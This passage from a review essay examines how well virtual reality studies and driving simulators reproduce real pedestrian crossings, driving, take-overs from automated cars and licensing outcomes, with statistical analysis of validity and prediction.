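Research on external displays depends heavily on virtual reality, because few cars have such displays and even fewer drive themselves. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2021), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, examined 31 experiments published between 2010 and 2020, many of which tested displays. All 31 used headsets. In 29 of them the participant dealt with one vehicle at a time, and only one experiment included several vehicles and several pedestrians. Researchers therefore rarely used the main advantage of virtual reality, the ability to stage situations too complicated or dangerous for a real street. The review covered only virtual studies, so it can't show what share of all display research is virtual.

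Four recent projects cover more varied people and situations than earlier work, but they still rely on virtual crossings. *eHMI for All* (2026) tested displays with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in virtual reality. *Crossing in the dark* (2026) noted that most research had involved younger people in daylight, and used a CAVE to study how older pedestrians respond to a slowly pulsing light at night. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) used virtual reality to evaluate a display that adapts to what the pedestrian seems about to do. *TransCAVE-E* (2026) describes a virtual testbed for such adaptive displays.

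*Are eHMIs always helpful?*, the multi-lane experiment described at the beginning, acknowledges some of the consequences. Its participants were university students, there were no other pedestrians, and the vehicles did not vary in type or speed. Participants also went through many similar crossings, which may have made the traffic more predictable than it would be on a street. The repetition matters particularly for displays, because people who repeatedly see the same light before a car stops will learn to trust it. Tran and colleagues raise a related concern that participants may start walking without really checking the display if the automated car always yields, as it did in 5 of the 31 studies.

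The Alcalá paper cites an experiment with real vehicles by Dey and colleagues (2021), which found that displays helped persuade people to cross only when the vehicle's speed did not make clear whether it would yield. This agrees with the Alcalá street test, where the display made people decide earlier when the car braked gently but had no significant effect when it braked hard. In the virtual copy, the display had an effect with both types of braking. A manufacturer with only the virtual results would therefore expect the display to help when the car brakes hard, where the street test found no clear benefit.

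A simple display can be tested on a real street without much difficulty. For a master's thesis at Delft, *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Autonomous Vehicles*, Barendse (2019) used LED strips on the front of a Toyota to show one of two pairs of words, "wait" and "walk" or "drive" and "brake". The same 28 people stood beside a public road, watched 360-degree videos and used an animated virtual scene, pressing a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Across the three settings combined, both pairs made people feel safe for longer when the car was stopping and for less time when it wasn't, with larger effects for "wait" and "walk". A similar test of the multi-lane street in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* would need several cars with displays, drivers who could repeat the same approach precisely, and participants who could stand in the road among the cars.

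## Driving in a simulator and on the road

Real driving is easier to record than a pedestrian's crossing among several automated cars, because researchers can fit an ordinary car with cameras and sensors and send it into traffic. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that directly compared driving in a simulator with driving on the road. The simulators in about half of the studies achieved absolute or relative validity, while those in about a third achieved neither.

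The studies measured different things, such as average speed, lane position and number of errors, and used different versions of "real" driving, so these figures don't mean that a new simulator has an even chance of being valid. Some simulators may also have passed only because too few people took part to reveal a difference.

### Why better equipment doesn't guarantee better results

Wynne and colleagues examined whether simulator fidelity explained the mixed results, but found no simple link between fidelity and validity. One likely reason is that each shortcoming of a simulator matters only in some tasks. The U.S. Department of Transportation gives the example of a simulator that draws road signs very accurately but has low fidelity for 90-degree turns, because drivers can't see the road they are about to turn into. *Driving simulator for evaluating the effects of road geometric design*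 suggests that differences in experimental procedure may also have hidden the effect of equipment.

A fairer test uses the same task in several simulators. Klüver and colleagues did this with 310 people, mostly Daimler employees, who either drove on a German autobahn or used one of five simulators. They followed a car traveling at 90 km/h and tried to stay 50 meters behind it while doing 20 short tasks, such as tuning a radio or entering an address. Two of the simulators were the same moving dome on a long rail, with the car turned so that the rail reproduced sideways motion in one and forward motion in the other. The other three simulators did not move.

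On the road, the average task took 27 seconds, and the standard deviation was about 16 centimeters for the car's position in the lane and about 0.12 seconds for its time gap to the car ahead. The regression results give the following differences from the road.

| | Variation in lane position | Variation in following time | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, rail used for sideways motion | −10% | +53% | +11% |
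| Moving, rail used for forward motion | +10% | +47% | +14% |
| Fixed, full car, 220-degree view | +30% | +95% | +14% |
| Fixed, full car, 82-degree view | +44% | +114% | +21% |
| Fixed, dashboard only, 83-degree view | +36% | +83% | +21% |

Motion clearly helped with lane keeping and following. The wider view probably helped a little, since the first two fixed simulators differed only in how much of the scene they showed. But people drove slightly more realistically with a seat and a dashboard than in a full car with a similar view, so some expensive components were not worth having. A review that ranks simulators from low to high fidelity combines all these features into one scale, which could easily hide the benefit of motion.

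Klüver and colleagues conclude that all five simulators had relative validity, because the differences between tasks were about the same as on the road. They also argue that the moving simulators had absolute validity for lane keeping and, less certainly, for task time. The claim about task time is generous, because they judged the gap between simulator and road against the differences between tasks, which were large. Placing a phone call took about 15 seconds, and entering an address took about 42. An extra 3 or 4 seconds is small by comparison, but it may matter to an engineer who needs to know how long a driver will look at a screen.

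Fixed simulators also produced age and sex differences that were small or absent in the moving simulators and the real car. In the fixed simulators, older participants (about 55 rather than 46), and especially older women, kept their lane and following distance less steadily. One explanation Klüver and colleagues consider is that drivers who feel the car move keep it in its lane almost automatically, while those who only see it move have to concentrate, which becomes harder with age when there is a second task. A researcher with only a fixed simulator might have concluded that women in their fifties are particularly unsafe when they use a navigation system.

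In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, Groeger and Murphy (2020) had 30 experienced drivers use two different simulators and take a driving test on the road. The two simulators produced largely the same values, but that agreement alone does not show that either simulator matches real driving, because both may lack the same features of the road.

### Speed

Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, list 16 earlier validation studies that measured or asked about speed. They judged that 11 showed relative validity but only one showed absolute validity without qualification. People drove faster than on the road in some simulators and slower in others.

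The difference between simulated and real driving speeds may depend on how demanding the road is. Knapper and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Bella, who compared speeds in a simulator with speed-gun measurements. The speeds agreed on nine demanding sections of road, but people drove faster in the simulator on two easy ones. This may be because a sharp bend limits speed in both settings, while speed on an easy road depends more on the driver's caution and sense of speed. A simulator tested only on difficult bends could therefore seem more accurate than it is.

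Knapper and colleagues had 16 people drive the same route near The Hague twice in a real car and twice in a fixed simulator with three screens. The average speeds below come from stretches with no extra task.

| | Road, first drive | Road, second drive | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, limit 50 km/h | 44.3 | 45.2 | 51.6 |
| Motorway, limit 100 km/h | 101.1 | 100.9 | 104.3 |

The simulated speeds were significantly higher on both types of road. Part of the gap may be due to speedometer error. Car speedometers tend to show more than the true speed, which the researchers measured by GPS, while the simulator's speedometer was exact. Someone who keeps the needle at 100 in both might be driving at 95 on the road. An error of that size would more than account for the motorway gap, but only about a third of the city gap. The real car also carried two observers, who may have made people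 drive more carefully.

In *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Road Tunnel Behavioural Studies*, Lioi, Portera and colleagues (2023) got opposite results for cars and trucks. They had 15 car drivers and 20 professional truck drivers drive through a virtual copy of the 13-kilometer Fréjus tunnel between Italy and France. They compared them with other drivers, whom security cameras had filmed at several points in the real tunnel.

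| | Speed in the simulator | Position in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | No significant difference | Significantly closer to the center |
| Trucks | Significantly lower at all but one camera | No significant difference |

At one camera, real trucks averaged 76.2 km/h and simulated trucks averaged 67.4 km/h. Lioi and colleagues point out that real truck drivers often exceed the tunnel's 70 km/h limit to make up for time lost at the border. The simulator had no border queue and no delivery to make. People should drive more boldly in a simulator because there is no danger, but they should also drive more slowly if they have no reason to hurry. The lack of a schedule seems to have had the larger effect on these truck drivers.

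The lane results have a simpler explanation, since a truck nearly fills its lane and the driver has little room to vary its position. But "no significant difference" is again weak evidence that the simulator matches the road. Car speeds at the last camera averaged 57.0 km/h in the tunnel and 53.4 km/h in the simulator, yet the study still reports this as absolute validity.

Lioi and colleagues also define relative validity more loosely than Blaauw or Klüver and colleagues do. They require the difference between simulator and road to have the same trend and sign at each measuring point. Suppose real trucks travel at 76 km/h on a straight section and 70 in a curve, and simulated ones at 67 and 69. The simulated trucks are slower in both places, so the sign is the same, yet the curve slows real trucks down and speeds simulated ones up. A consistent sign therefore doesn't establish that a change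 to the road will have the same effect in both settings. This matters for the Fréjus simulator because the researchers also used it to predict how drivers would react to a new ventilation system on the tunnel wall.

### Lane position

Lane keeping is often worse in a simulator even when speed is accurate. Blaauw found this in 1982. In Reed and Green's *Comparison of driver performance on-road and in a low-cost simulator*, six men and six women drove on a freeway and in a fixed simulator while dialing a phone. Their speed control was comparable in the two settings, but they kept their lane less precisely in the simulator. The simulator showed either a detailed color scene or a dark one with little more than the edges of the road. According to Klüver and colleagues, the detailed scene did not improve driving, which again suggests that the missing sensation of movement is the main problem.

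The difference can look much larger when researchers count mistakes. In *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle*, Hanowski, Morgan and colleagues put the same recording equipment in a real truck and a truck simulator. Drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road.

A rate two and a half times as high does not require driving that is two and a half times as unsteady. Suppose a truck has half a meter to spare on each side, and its position varies around the middle of the lane in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s* meters. The proportion of time it spends over a line is

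P(|Z| > 0.5 / s)

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. With *s* at 0.20 meters, the truck is over a line 1.2 percent of the time. If *s* rises by only 16 percent, to 0.232 meters, the figure is 3.1 percent, or two and a half times as much. An increase of 30 percent, as in the best of Daimler's fixed simulators, would more than quadruple it. The truck study and the Daimler study may therefore have found errors of a similar size and expressed them differently.

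In a driving test, however, the count itself matters. If an examiner failed anyone with more than 20 lane departures an hour, the average driver would pass in the real truck but fail in the simulator. Test scores also differed between the simulator and the truck, although how they differed depended on which one the drivers had trained in. Hanowski and colleagues conclude that simulation may not be appropriate for testing performance on the road.

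### Following distance

Daimler's simulators had the most trouble reproducing how steadily drivers keep their distance from the car ahead. Even in the moving dome, following time varied about 50% more than on the road, possibly because the dome's rail is too short to reproduce more than about a fifth of the forward motion.

Another possible explanation is the behavior of other drivers. On the autobahn, a car could pull into the 50-meter gap ahead, forcing the participant to restart the task. The simulated cars were programmed never to do this. Klüver and colleagues found that people on the road stayed closer to the car ahead and suggest that they were trying to keep others out. A shorter gap leaves less room for variation, which could make real drivers look steadier. If so, the simulator needs more assertive traffic as well as a longer rail.

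### Braking and real emergencies

In *Driver Reaction Time in Crash Avoidance Research*, McGehee, Mazzae and Baldwin (2000) staged a similar emergency at an intersection in the Iowa Driving Simulator and on a test track. Total braking reaction times averaged 2.2 seconds in the simulator and 2.3 on the track, and drivers began to steer after 1.64 and 1.67 seconds, respectively. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 2 meters in the time separating the two braking averages. The agreement is unusually close, perhaps because people have no time during a sudden emergency to remember that they are in a simulator.

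Some reactions match between simulator and car better than others. In *Comparison of driver distraction evaluations across two simulator platforms*, Chrysler, Cooper and colleagues (2013) gave drivers nearly identical tasks in two simulators and in a real car on a closed course. Drivers' speeds and responses to sounds followed closely matching patterns in all three. Their responses to visual alerts were different in the real car, so testing on a real road may matter more for a warning light than for a warning tone.

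Everyday emergencies are harder to compare with simulated ones because nobody sets them up in advance. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) analyzed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after the image of the car ahead began growing fast enough to signal danger, and they reacted faster in more urgent situations. Earlier research had suggested reaction times of 1.5 seconds or more after an event such as a brake light coming on.

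These figures can both be right because they are measured from different moments. If the car ahead brakes gently from far away, its brake lights may come on seconds before the driver behind needs to respond. Reaction time therefore depends on the situation as much as on the driver, and a simulator experiment will reproduce it only if the danger develops at the same rate as on the road. Near-crash recordings are also biased because they leave out drivers who braked early enough to avoid a near-crash.

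### Whether the effect of distraction carries over

A simulator that gets drivers' speed wrong may still show correctly how much a distraction changes it. Knapper and colleagues tested this by asking their 16 drivers to find their way with a navigation system on one drive and a paper map on another.

| | Navigation system | Paper map | Effect of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on the road | 45.0 km/h | 47.5 km/h | +2.5 km/h |
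| Speed in the simulator | 48.3 km/h | 49.0 km/h | +0.7 km/h |
| Wrong turns on the road | 0.13 | 1.50 | +1.37 |
| Wrong turns in the simulator | 0.00 | 1.44 | +1.44 |

The effect on wrong turns was almost the same in the simulator as on the road. The effect on speed went in the same direction but was less than a third as large in the simulator. Knapper and colleagues still count this as relative validity because the two effects were not significantly different, but that is a lenient test with only 16 drivers. The comparison was also imperfect because people always used the map on their second road drive, when they may have been more comfortable with the route.

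The drivers also answered questions over the phone while driving on a ring road. They slowed down while talking where the limit was 80 or 100 km/h, both in the car and in the simulator. In the 50 and 100 km/h zones, the effect of talking on speed differed between the car and the simulator. The probabilities of differences that large arising by chance alone were 5.2 and 7.5 percent, respectively, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for counting them against relative validity. Talking also made speed less steady in the simulator's 100 km/h zone but hardly did so on the road, and this difference was significant.

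One cause may be the phone, which was hands-free in the car and handheld in the simulator. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the simulator from the effect of holding a phone. It supports using this simulator to test whether a distraction slows drivers, but not to estimate by how much.

Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler, in *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, tested a smartphone app that advised drivers about upcoming traffic lights. The app reduced speeding both in the simulator and on the road, but by less on the road. A city that relied on the simulator would correctly expect a benefit but overestimate its size.

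### Taking back control from an automated car

Some automated cars drive themselves only under certain conditions and need a person to take over when they reach a limit. They alert the driver with a take-over request, such as a sound or a vibrating seat. The take-over time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that researchers generally detect this action when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 percent. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the obstacle or other limit.

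Most evidence on take-over times comes from simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants, and only five of the studies used a real car. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues found that fidelity did not help to predict take-over times. They put the five real-car studies in the same category as 40 studies with moving simulators, so this finding does not show that simulators give the same times as real cars.

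Liang and colleagues calculated a much shorter average for real cars, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers. A car at 100 km/h travels 44 meters farther in 2.72 seconds than in 1.14. However, the drivers and tasks differed. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, note that self-driving test vehicles carry trained safety drivers who are supposed to stay alert. Many simulator participants were reading, watching a video or using a phone when the request to take over came. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average, which is most of the gap between the two averages.

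Take-over times also depend on how long people think they have. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers took over in 2.1 seconds when they had 5 seconds to do so, and in 2.9 seconds when they had 7. They could evidently have responded faster in the second case, so the longer time partly reflects a choice to look around first and shouldn't be treated as the limit of human ability.

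### Expected requests and surprises

To take over, a driver must notice the request, understand the traffic, choose what to do and move their hands and feet into position. A driver who expects the request can do some of this in advance, for example by watching the road with a foot near the brake. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, people who could anticipate the request responded about half a second faster. Drivers also took over an average of one second faster the second time in an experiment than the first.

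When drivers respond faster after the first event, the average from a simulator session is too optimistic for a rare event on a real trip. Suppose a driver takes 3.7 seconds to respond the first time and 2.7 seconds on each of the next four occasions. The session average is 2.9 seconds, but a driver whose car has worked perfectly for months is closer to the first case. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 27 meters in the 0.8 seconds between the two. Even the first event in an experiment is not a complete surprise, because participants expect something to happen.

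De Winter and colleagues raise several related objections. The typical experiment lasts about 36 minutes, which gives people little time to become drowsy or bored. The car issued a take-over request in 93 percent of the take-over times that Zhang and colleagues collected. But people initiated about three-quarters of the 159,840 disengagements, occasions on which test vehicles stopped driving themselves, that Boggs and colleagues (2020) studied. In crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, the system failed to detect the hazard and issued no request. A simulator experiment that always sounds an alarm can't show how people will respond to a failure the car doesn't detect.

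They also doubt that the usual emergency is realistic. At 120 km/h, a 7-second time budget means the car has detected an obstacle 233 meters ahead. A car that can do that reliably should also be able to brake by itself.

Road experiments have mostly used gentler situations. In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) studied non-urgent take-overs in real traffic, using a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a person secretly acts as the automation. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues used the same technique in traffic jams with eight professional driving assessors, who described their thoughts aloud. The assessors were presumably far more attentive than ordinary drivers.

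Simulator studies had found that people respond later and swerve more aggressively after a period of automated driving, and that a longer period makes this worse. The closest test of these findings, *Automation Aftereffects* by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, used a real car on a closed track. Its 17 drivers came upon road works after driving manually and after short and long periods of automation. All of them switched the automation off well before the road works, and none crashed. This is reassuring about early requests to take back control, but not about late ones, which would be much more dangerous to test. Another experiment, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, included a request 18 seconds before a possible collision, compared with the 5 to 7 seconds common in simulators.

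As with street crossing, researchers can therefore check only the easy cases on a road. They have largely not measured how much urgent take-overs in a simulator differ from those in traffic.

### Simulator sickness and the people who drop out

Simulators make some people feel sick, with symptoms that include nausea, disorientation and sore eyes. A common explanation is that people see movement that their balance organs do not detect. In Klüver and colleagues' study, the average score on a standard sickness questionnaire was 6 after the real drive and between 13 and 24 after the simulated ones. Among the simulators, the average was lowest in the dome with sideways motion and highest with three flat screens, but scores varied so much between people that this order is uncertain.

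More detailed graphics can reduce simulator sickness or make it worse. They give a stronger impression of movement, which may worsen the conflict with the balance organs if the simulator stays still. *A meta-analysis of simulator sickness as a function of simulator fidelity* (De Winkel, Talsma and Happee, 2022) combined 41 studies that varied the equipment while keeping the driving conditions the same. Sickness decreased as visual fidelity increased, but the results suggest that this benefit may disappear in fixed simulators. The researchers call for further experiments to settle the question.

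Drivers who feel sick in the simulator but stay in the experiment can distort its results. Klüver and colleagues found that people with more symptoms varied their following distance more and took longer on the tasks, though their lane keeping was no worse. They also describe a helicopter simulator study in which 67 percent of the pilots who felt sick changed how they flew to avoid unpleasant maneuvers. A driver who does the same might take corners slowly or brake gently, and a researcher could mistake this for caution.

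Drivers who leave cause a different problem, because the people who remain may not be typical. Mullen and colleagues (2010) found that older drivers who quit because of sickness had driven better than those who finished. Suppose 100 older people start an experiment and 20 become too sick to continue. If those 20 would have made 6 errors each and the other 80 make 10 each, the researcher reports an average of 10 errors. In a real car, where nobody drops out, the same 100 people would average 9.2. The simulator would seem to make driving worse even if it had no effect.

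Testing the same people in both settings prevents this error if the researcher compares only those who finished both. Knapper and colleagues excluded one of their 21 participants for sickness and four more because the car's computer had failed to record both of their drives. Their comparison is fair for the 16 who remained, but it can't be used to judge how well the simulator works for people who can't tolerate it. Researchers can also reduce dropout. Knapper and colleagues split the route in two so that people could rest, and they cite evidence that waiting two days between a practice drive and the experiment reduces sickness in older adults.

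## Whether a simulator score predicts how a person will drive

Studies usually compare drivers' average speeds, lane positions and reaction times in a simulator with those on the road. But a driving examiner, or a doctor deciding whether an 80-year-old should keep a license, has to judge one person. They need simulator scores that predict that person's real driving (predictive validity), and matching averages don't guarantee this. The same problem affects models of a particular driver, which may reproduce habits the driver doesn't have in a real car.

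Researchers usually use a correlation, *r*, to measure whether two sets of scores rank people alike. It is 1 when the scores line up perfectly and 0 when knowing one score doesn't help you guess the other. Suppose an examiner uses a simulator to pick out the worst tenth of drivers. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, this is how often the examiner would be right.

| Correlation between simulator and road | Selected drivers who really are in the worst tenth on the road |
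|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 56% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, about two out of three selected drivers don't belong in the group.

### The Ohio licensing study

In July 2017, Ohio began a trial in which driver's license applicants took a virtual driving assessment just before the road exam. In *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination*, Grethlein, Winston and colleagues (2020) describe the equipment as an ordinary desktop computer with headphones, a steering wheel and pedals. After a practice drive, applicants spent about eight minutes on a planned route with hazards such as crosswalks, construction zones and a car ahead that braked suddenly. During the trial, neither applicants nor examiners saw the results, so a bad virtual drive couldn't influence the road exam.

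Walshe, Elliott and colleagues (2022), in *Novel use of a virtual driving assessment to classify driver skill*, sorted 33,249 of these drives into four classes. They used principal component analysis to condense many related measurements into a few combined ones, then cluster analysis to group drivers with similar profiles. They combined the resulting 20 clusters into the four classes, which they named without looking at the road exam results. NICHD's *Computerized assessment may identify new drivers at risk for unsafe driving* (2022), a summary from the U.S. child health institute that funded the work, gives each class's size and road exam results.

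| Class | Share of applicants | Likelihood of failing the road exam |
|---|---|---|
| No issues | 25% | 29% below average |
| Minor issues | 41% | 11% below average |
| Major issues | 16% | 34% above average |
| Major issues with aggression | 18% | 19% above average |

The most reckless class of drivers did not fail the driving test most often. Perhaps some people who speed in a simulator can control a car well enough to drive safely in front of an examiner.

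In *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023), Elizabeth Walshe and colleagues then linked the virtual drives of 16,914 new drivers under 25 to police crash records. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, which ran the study, all had passed the road exam on the day of their virtual drive, between July 2017 and December 2019. The crash records ended in mid-March 2020, so the study followed the last people licensed for only about three months.

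Survival analysis allows for these unequal periods. At each point after licensing, it compares only the people who are still in the records and have not yet crashed. The study used a common version, the Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b)

Here *h*(*t*) is the rate at which drivers in a class have their first crash at time *t* after licensing. The baseline rate *h*₀(*t*) can fall as people gain experience, but the multiplier for the class, exp(*b*), is constant by assumption.

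Drivers in the class with no issues had a crash risk 10 percent below average (95 percent interval, 6 to 13 percent below). Those in the worst class, which the researchers now called "major issues with dangerous behavior", had a risk 11 percent above average (1 to 22 percent above). These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and neighborhood socioeconomic status. People who got their licenses at 18, when Ohio no longer requires driver training, had a risk 16 percent above average, so being licensed at that age was at least as good a warning sign as being in the worst simulator class.

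### What an 11 percent difference can support

In *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022) counted 142.9 crashes per 1,000 new Ohio drivers under 25 in their first year. If that average applied to the virtual assessment study, the best class would have about 129 crashes per 1,000 and the worst about 159. A state could reasonably use that difference of 30 crashes per 1,000 to decide where to offer extra training.

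The same difference is of very little use in predicting whether one teenager will crash. These rates imply that about 12 percent of drivers in the best class and 15 percent in the worst would crash within a year, so around 85 of every 100 drivers in the worst class would not crash that year. If the worst class made up 18 percent of new drivers, as it did among applicants, and the state refused to license any of them, it would prevent about 20 percent of the crashes, compared with 18 percent if it refused the same number of drivers at random.

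The real road exam doesn't strongly predict crashes either. Walshe, Romer and colleagues found that the crash rate over the first year was 8 percent higher for each time a driver had previously failed the exam. Crash rates differed much more by neighborhood, with 176 crashes per 1,000 drivers in the tenth of neighborhoods with the lowest income and education, compared with 98 in the highest tenth.

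Individual results on the road exam were also hard to predict. Grethlein and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company that supplies the assessment, used machine learning to predict results from the virtual drives of 4,308 applicants. Their models were right about 76 percent of the time, but guessing that everyone would pass would have been right 74.6 percent of the time. Given one applicant who failed and one who passed, the models ranked the one who failed as the greater risk about two times in three. Although many of the predictions were wrong, the applicants expected to fail did fail about three times as often as the others.

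The Ohio team's proposed uses for the assessment include coaching, screening applicants before the road exam, and replacing the exam completely in an emergency such as the pandemic (Medical Xpress, 2020). The results give some support to coaching and screening, where a mistake might mean someone takes an extra lesson, but they are much too weak to justify using the assessment alone to decide who may drive.

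Flaura Winston, one of the study's authors, invented a virtual driving assessment and has an ownership interest in Diagnostic Driving, which licenses the technology from the hospital. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2023), which published the study, states that two of the authors have a financial stake, that these two had no contact with participants, and that outside reviewers approved the analyses. An inventor can't easily influence police crash records, but there is more room for judgment in how to group drivers and how strongly to describe a small effect.

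### Testing the same people in both settings

Smaller studies have compared each person's simulator score with their driving on a road. In *Older adult driving performance assessed under simulated and on-road conditions*, Costello, Barco and colleagues (2024) tested 61 people aged 66 to 92 and recorded errors with the same system in both settings. They found only modest correspondence between the two and concluded that simulated driving can't serve as a clear proxy for the road test.

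Visual attention and basic cognition helped explain performance both in the simulator and on the road. But physical mobility and spatial reasoning were related only to the simulator results, while age and a test of sensorimotor processing were related only to the road results. A low simulator score may therefore partly reflect difficulties that matter less in a car.

Groeger and Murphy's drivers are a more extreme case. In both a full-size and a desktop simulator, they did seven kinds of task, such as following a car, taking curves and avoiding a pedestrian. Their overall scores in the two simulators correlated at 0.63, but the correlation between those scores and their errors on a road test was only 0.11 for the full-size simulator and 0.05 for the desktop one. Eleven of the 30 drivers made an error on the road dangerous enough to fail Ireland's driving test, and those 11 did not do significantly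 worse than the others in either simulator.

Aksan, Hacker and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, reached a more favorable view. They compared younger drivers (average age 35) with older ones (average age 77). Seventy-nine people took part in up to four simulated drives, and 62 of them also drove an instrumented car for 45 minutes. A driving instructor who didn't know the simulator results counted their on-road errors from video. Older drivers did worse overall, and at changing lanes, keeping their lane and controlling speed, both in the simulator and on the road. The age groups did not differ in stopping or turning in either setting.

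Individual scores matched less well.

| Measure | Correlation between simulator and road |
|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 0.37 |
| Lane changing | 0.36 |
| Turning | 0.22 |
| Speed control | 0.16 |
| Stopping | 0.13 |
| Overall performance | 0.44 |

Part of the overall correlation comes from combining the two age groups. If older people do worse in both settings, the scores will correlate even if the simulator can't distinguish one 77-year-old from another. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 among people in the same age group. One of the published spreads looks like a misprint, but any plausible value gives about the same answer. A doctor already knows a patient's age, so 0.3 is the more relevant figure. The study also left out 28 people who felt sick in the simulator, and a screening program would need some other way to test such people.

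### Licensing drivers on what they notice

Britain has made learner drivers take a screen-based hazard perception test since 2002. Candidates watch clips filmed or animated from the driver's point of view and press a button as soon as they notice a developing hazard, such as a car emerging from a side road. They earn up to five points for each hazard, depending on how early they respond. They don't steer or brake, so the test reproduces much less of driving than the Ohio assessment does.

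Scores on such tests are nevertheless related to crashes. Horswill, Hill and Wetton, in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, studied the test that Queensland, Australia, introduced in 2008. Drivers who scored below the researchers' pass mark were 25 percent more likely to crash while driving in the following year, with an interval of 6 to 48 percent. The analysis controlled for age, sex and how much people drove. The difference in risk is about the same as that between the best and worst classes in Ohio (1.11 / 0.90 = 1.23). However, the researchers used a statistical procedure to find the pass mark that best separated the drivers. If they chose and tested it on the same crashes, the 25 percent figure is probably somewhat too high.

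Horswill, Anstey and colleagues found a similar association in *The crash involvement of older drivers is associated with their hazard perception latencies*. Among 271 drivers aged 65 and over, those who responded more slowly to hazards tended to report more crashes.

In *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, Raftery and Wundersitz (2026) consider these tests useful for licensing but advise against labeling a person unsafe based on the result alone. The strongest evidence they found distinguishes only people who need at least three attempts to pass from those who pass the first time. It gives little reason to think that someone who barely passes is more dangerous than someone who passes easily.

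In 2015, Britain began replacing the filmed clips in its hazard perception test with computer-generated ones. Researchers had linked scores on the original test to collisions, but nobody had validated the new clips. In *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025) tested 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners on 16 of them. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 points out of 100 and the learners 48.3. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and the study's rank test implies that a randomly chosen experienced driver would outscore a randomly chosen learner only about 60 percent of the time.

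Three hazards were available in both forms, and people scored higher on the filmed versions. The size of this difference is uncertain with so few clips, but an old pass mark may not mean the same thing after a change in graphics. Helman and colleagues recommend checking whether scores on the new clips are related to collisions, which would require thousands of drivers.

Scores also become less useful if practice improves them without improving driving. An earlier study found that 96 percent of British candidates used training materials to prepare for the test. Raftery and Wundersitz describe a 40-minute training program that made new California drivers better at spotting hazards but did not reduce crashes overall, although trained young men did crash less. A longer program, with weekly sessions for six weeks, reduced heavy braking and speeding in people's own cars, so at least some of what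 people learn on a screen can carry over to real driving.

### How much poor measurement can explain

A weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator and the road require different abilities. Scores also contain chance errors, which make two measurements agree less well. The expected correlation is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfectly repeatable score.

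Groeger and Murphy's results make it possible to estimate how much chance error lowered the correlation. The correlation of 0.63 between their simulators can serve as the reliability of the simulator scores. For the road test, one measure of reliability is the internal consistency of the errors, which was 0.74. The square root of 0.63 × 0.74 is 0.68, so chance error should have reduced the true correlation by about a third. Correcting for this raises the observed correlation from 0.11 to only 0.16. Even if the road test's reliability were 0.4, perhaps because people drive better on some days than on others, the corrected correlation would be 0.22.

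A narrow range of drivers also weakens correlations, for the same reason that height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. If the spread of ability in the population is *u* times as wide as in the sample, the correlation becomes

r′ = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Doubling the spread would raise the correlation from 0.16 to 0.31. That correction is generous, because Groeger and Murphy's drivers already differed greatly on the road. They averaged 23 faults with a standard deviation of 16, and more than half would have failed the test. The restriction is clearer in the Ohio crash study, which included only people who had just passed the road exam.

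With 30 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.11 runs from −0.26 to 0.45, and the interval around Aksan and colleagues' 0.44 runs from 0.21 to 0.62. A true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 would fit both studies, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Aksan and colleagues also averaged each person's scores over several drives, which reduces chance error. If a single drive has a reliability of 0.4, the average of four has a reliability of 0.73, enough to raise an observed correlation from 0.3 to 0.4.

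Crashes are a particularly noisy measure because most drivers, good or bad, have none in a given year. Suppose drivers' underlying crash rates have a standard deviation half as large as Ohio's average of 0.143 crashes per driver. Even a test that measured every driver's risk exactly would then have a correlation of only 0.19 with the next year's crashes. A low correlation with crashes is therefore weak evidence against a test.

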